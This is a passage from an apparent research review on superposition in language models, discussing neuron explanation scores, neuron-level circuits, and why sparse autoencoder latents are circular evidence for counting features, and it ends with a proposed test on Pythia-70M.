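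The greater superposition in early layers seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, where early neurons had the highest explanation scores. One neuron from layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model suggests an explanation. It activates on a huge variety of phrases, but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples contained the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". An explainer that saw only those examples could write a simple description that fit most of them. Early neurons may therefore score well because their strongest activations are easy to describe, even if they have more functions than later ones. Researchers could test this with labels that cover the full range of activations.

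On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, especially for programming languages and facts about people, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Some features may also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. These results are a few years old and come from one family of models, but they don't support the idea that every feature becomes harder to locate as models grow.

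#### Directions that are easier to explain

Comparing neurons with other directions in the same layer provides another kind of evidence. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the directions that Bills and colleagues found by optimisation had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this search is possible because the score changes smoothly with the direction if the simulated activations stay fixed, so an optimiser can calculate how to change the direction to raise the score.

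This suggests that features may not align with neurons, but it isn't specific evidence for superposition. In the rotated example, a search would also find two directions that are much easier to explain than the neurons, although there are only two features. To support superposition, the search would have to find, in the layer, over 6,400 directions with distinct functions that the network can tell apart.

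*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early comparison on Pythia-70M, also found that SAE latents scored higher than the alternatives, including neurons and random directions. It applied OpenAI's scoring procedure to between 40 and 150 units of each kind. This result has the same limitation as the direction search, because finding better-aligned directions can raise the score whether or not there are more features than neurons.

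#### Circuits made of neurons

More recent work compares neurons and latents by how many of each it takes to explain a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It looks for a small circuit that explains why the model prefers the right verb, such as "are" after "The parents".

To test a circuit, they held every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

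faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with no units) / (preference of the full model − preference with no units)

For example, if the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and a model with no working units by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also held the circuit at its average, which should remove most of the preference.

About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of SAE latents were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they treated a layer's outputs as its neurons, when those outputs are mixtures of the neurons' activations. Circuits of these outputs had to be about 100 times larger. A better method for estimating each unit's contribution removed the rest of the latents' advantage.

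Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for particular steps of a task, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This is evidence against the view that neurons are useless as units. It is also relevant to a prediction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that networks relying heavily on superposition are unlikely to have many features confined to one or a few neurons.

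However, a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. The 200 neurons may have other functions that sentences about subjects and verbs never activate. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy model with 20 features in ten dimensions. The features were split into two sets of ten, and those within each set always occurred together. The model stored the features in each set almost at right angles to one another. Anyone who tested only one set would have seen ten features in ten dimensions, with almost no sign of superposition.

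The comparison with latents also depends on how experimenters treat the part of the activations that an SAE doesn't reconstruct. Arora and colleagues let circuits include this error as a unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps it at its normal value, so that adding the SAEs doesn't change the model's output. In both cases, some of the behaviour may depend on information that no latent represents.

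*MIB* found that latents were no better than standard dimensions at locating an algorithm's variables, which agrees with the circuit results. Latents therefore seem to have an advantage when people or models describe what activates a unit, but not necessarily when researchers look for the units behind a behaviour. Neither result settles whether the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

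### Why SAE latents can't serve as the labels

Using SAE latents as labelled directions to test superposition would be circular. An SAE assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and the experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary before training, so the number of latents can't be evidence that the network has that many features. This matters if the test needs more labelled directions than there are dimensions, because SAEs would otherwise be an easy source of them. A typical dictionary has many times more latents than its layer has dimensions, and many latents already have descriptions.

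An SAE can make a layer appear to have superposition when it has none. Suppose a layer has one neuron for "red" and one for "triangle", with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A red triangle gives (1, 1). A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly, but it needs both latents for a red triangle.

With a third latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can use that latent for red triangles and keep the other two for things that are only red or only triangular. The reconstruction is still perfect and no input needs more than one latent, so this solution scores better on the training objective, which rewards sparsity. The network still has only two features, at right angles, but the dictionary looks like superposition because it has three latents in two dimensions, with overlaps of 0.71, and each has a sensible description.

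Real dictionaries present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Gulko and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes for the same layer. If every latent were a feature, that layer would have three different numbers of features.

Latents can also merge features instead of adding extra ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that latents become polysemantic when features often occur together, even if the features aren't correlated. For example, two independent features that are each active half the time occur together in 25 per cent of inputs, although their correlation is zero. Two features that are each active 1 per cent of the time, and together half of that time, have a correlation of about 0.5 but occur together in only 0.5 per cent of inputs. On this account, the first pair is more likely to be merged. This especially complicates testing whether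 features that occur together share less, because the SAE might have created the pattern.

Good scores don't remove the circularity. SAEs can get good autointerp scores on random networks, and Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Good reconstruction doesn't remove it either, as the results on *SynthSAEBench* showed.

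*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to measure how much superposition a network has. Researchers can check the result in a toy model, where the true number of features is known, but not in a trained language model. The measure may still be useful for comparing networks if the SAEs make similar mistakes in each.

A less circular test would start with properties that people have named in advance. To find a direction for "June", for example, researchers could take the layer's average activations on texts containing the word and subtract its average on similar texts without it. This doesn't assume how many features the layer has. Pythia-70M would be a practical model to start with because it has only about 2,000 neurons per layer. Researchers could choose 4,000 two-word phrases and test whether a single decoder can recover all of them from one layer on new text.

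Researchers would need to repeat the test on a random network as a control, and use interventions to find out whether the model uses the directions. If the trained network passed and the random one failed, that would be strong evidence that the layer had learned to represent more features than it has neurons. If the trained network failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not represent those particular phrases. Even a successful test would give only a minimum number of features, since it would count only those someone had thought to name.
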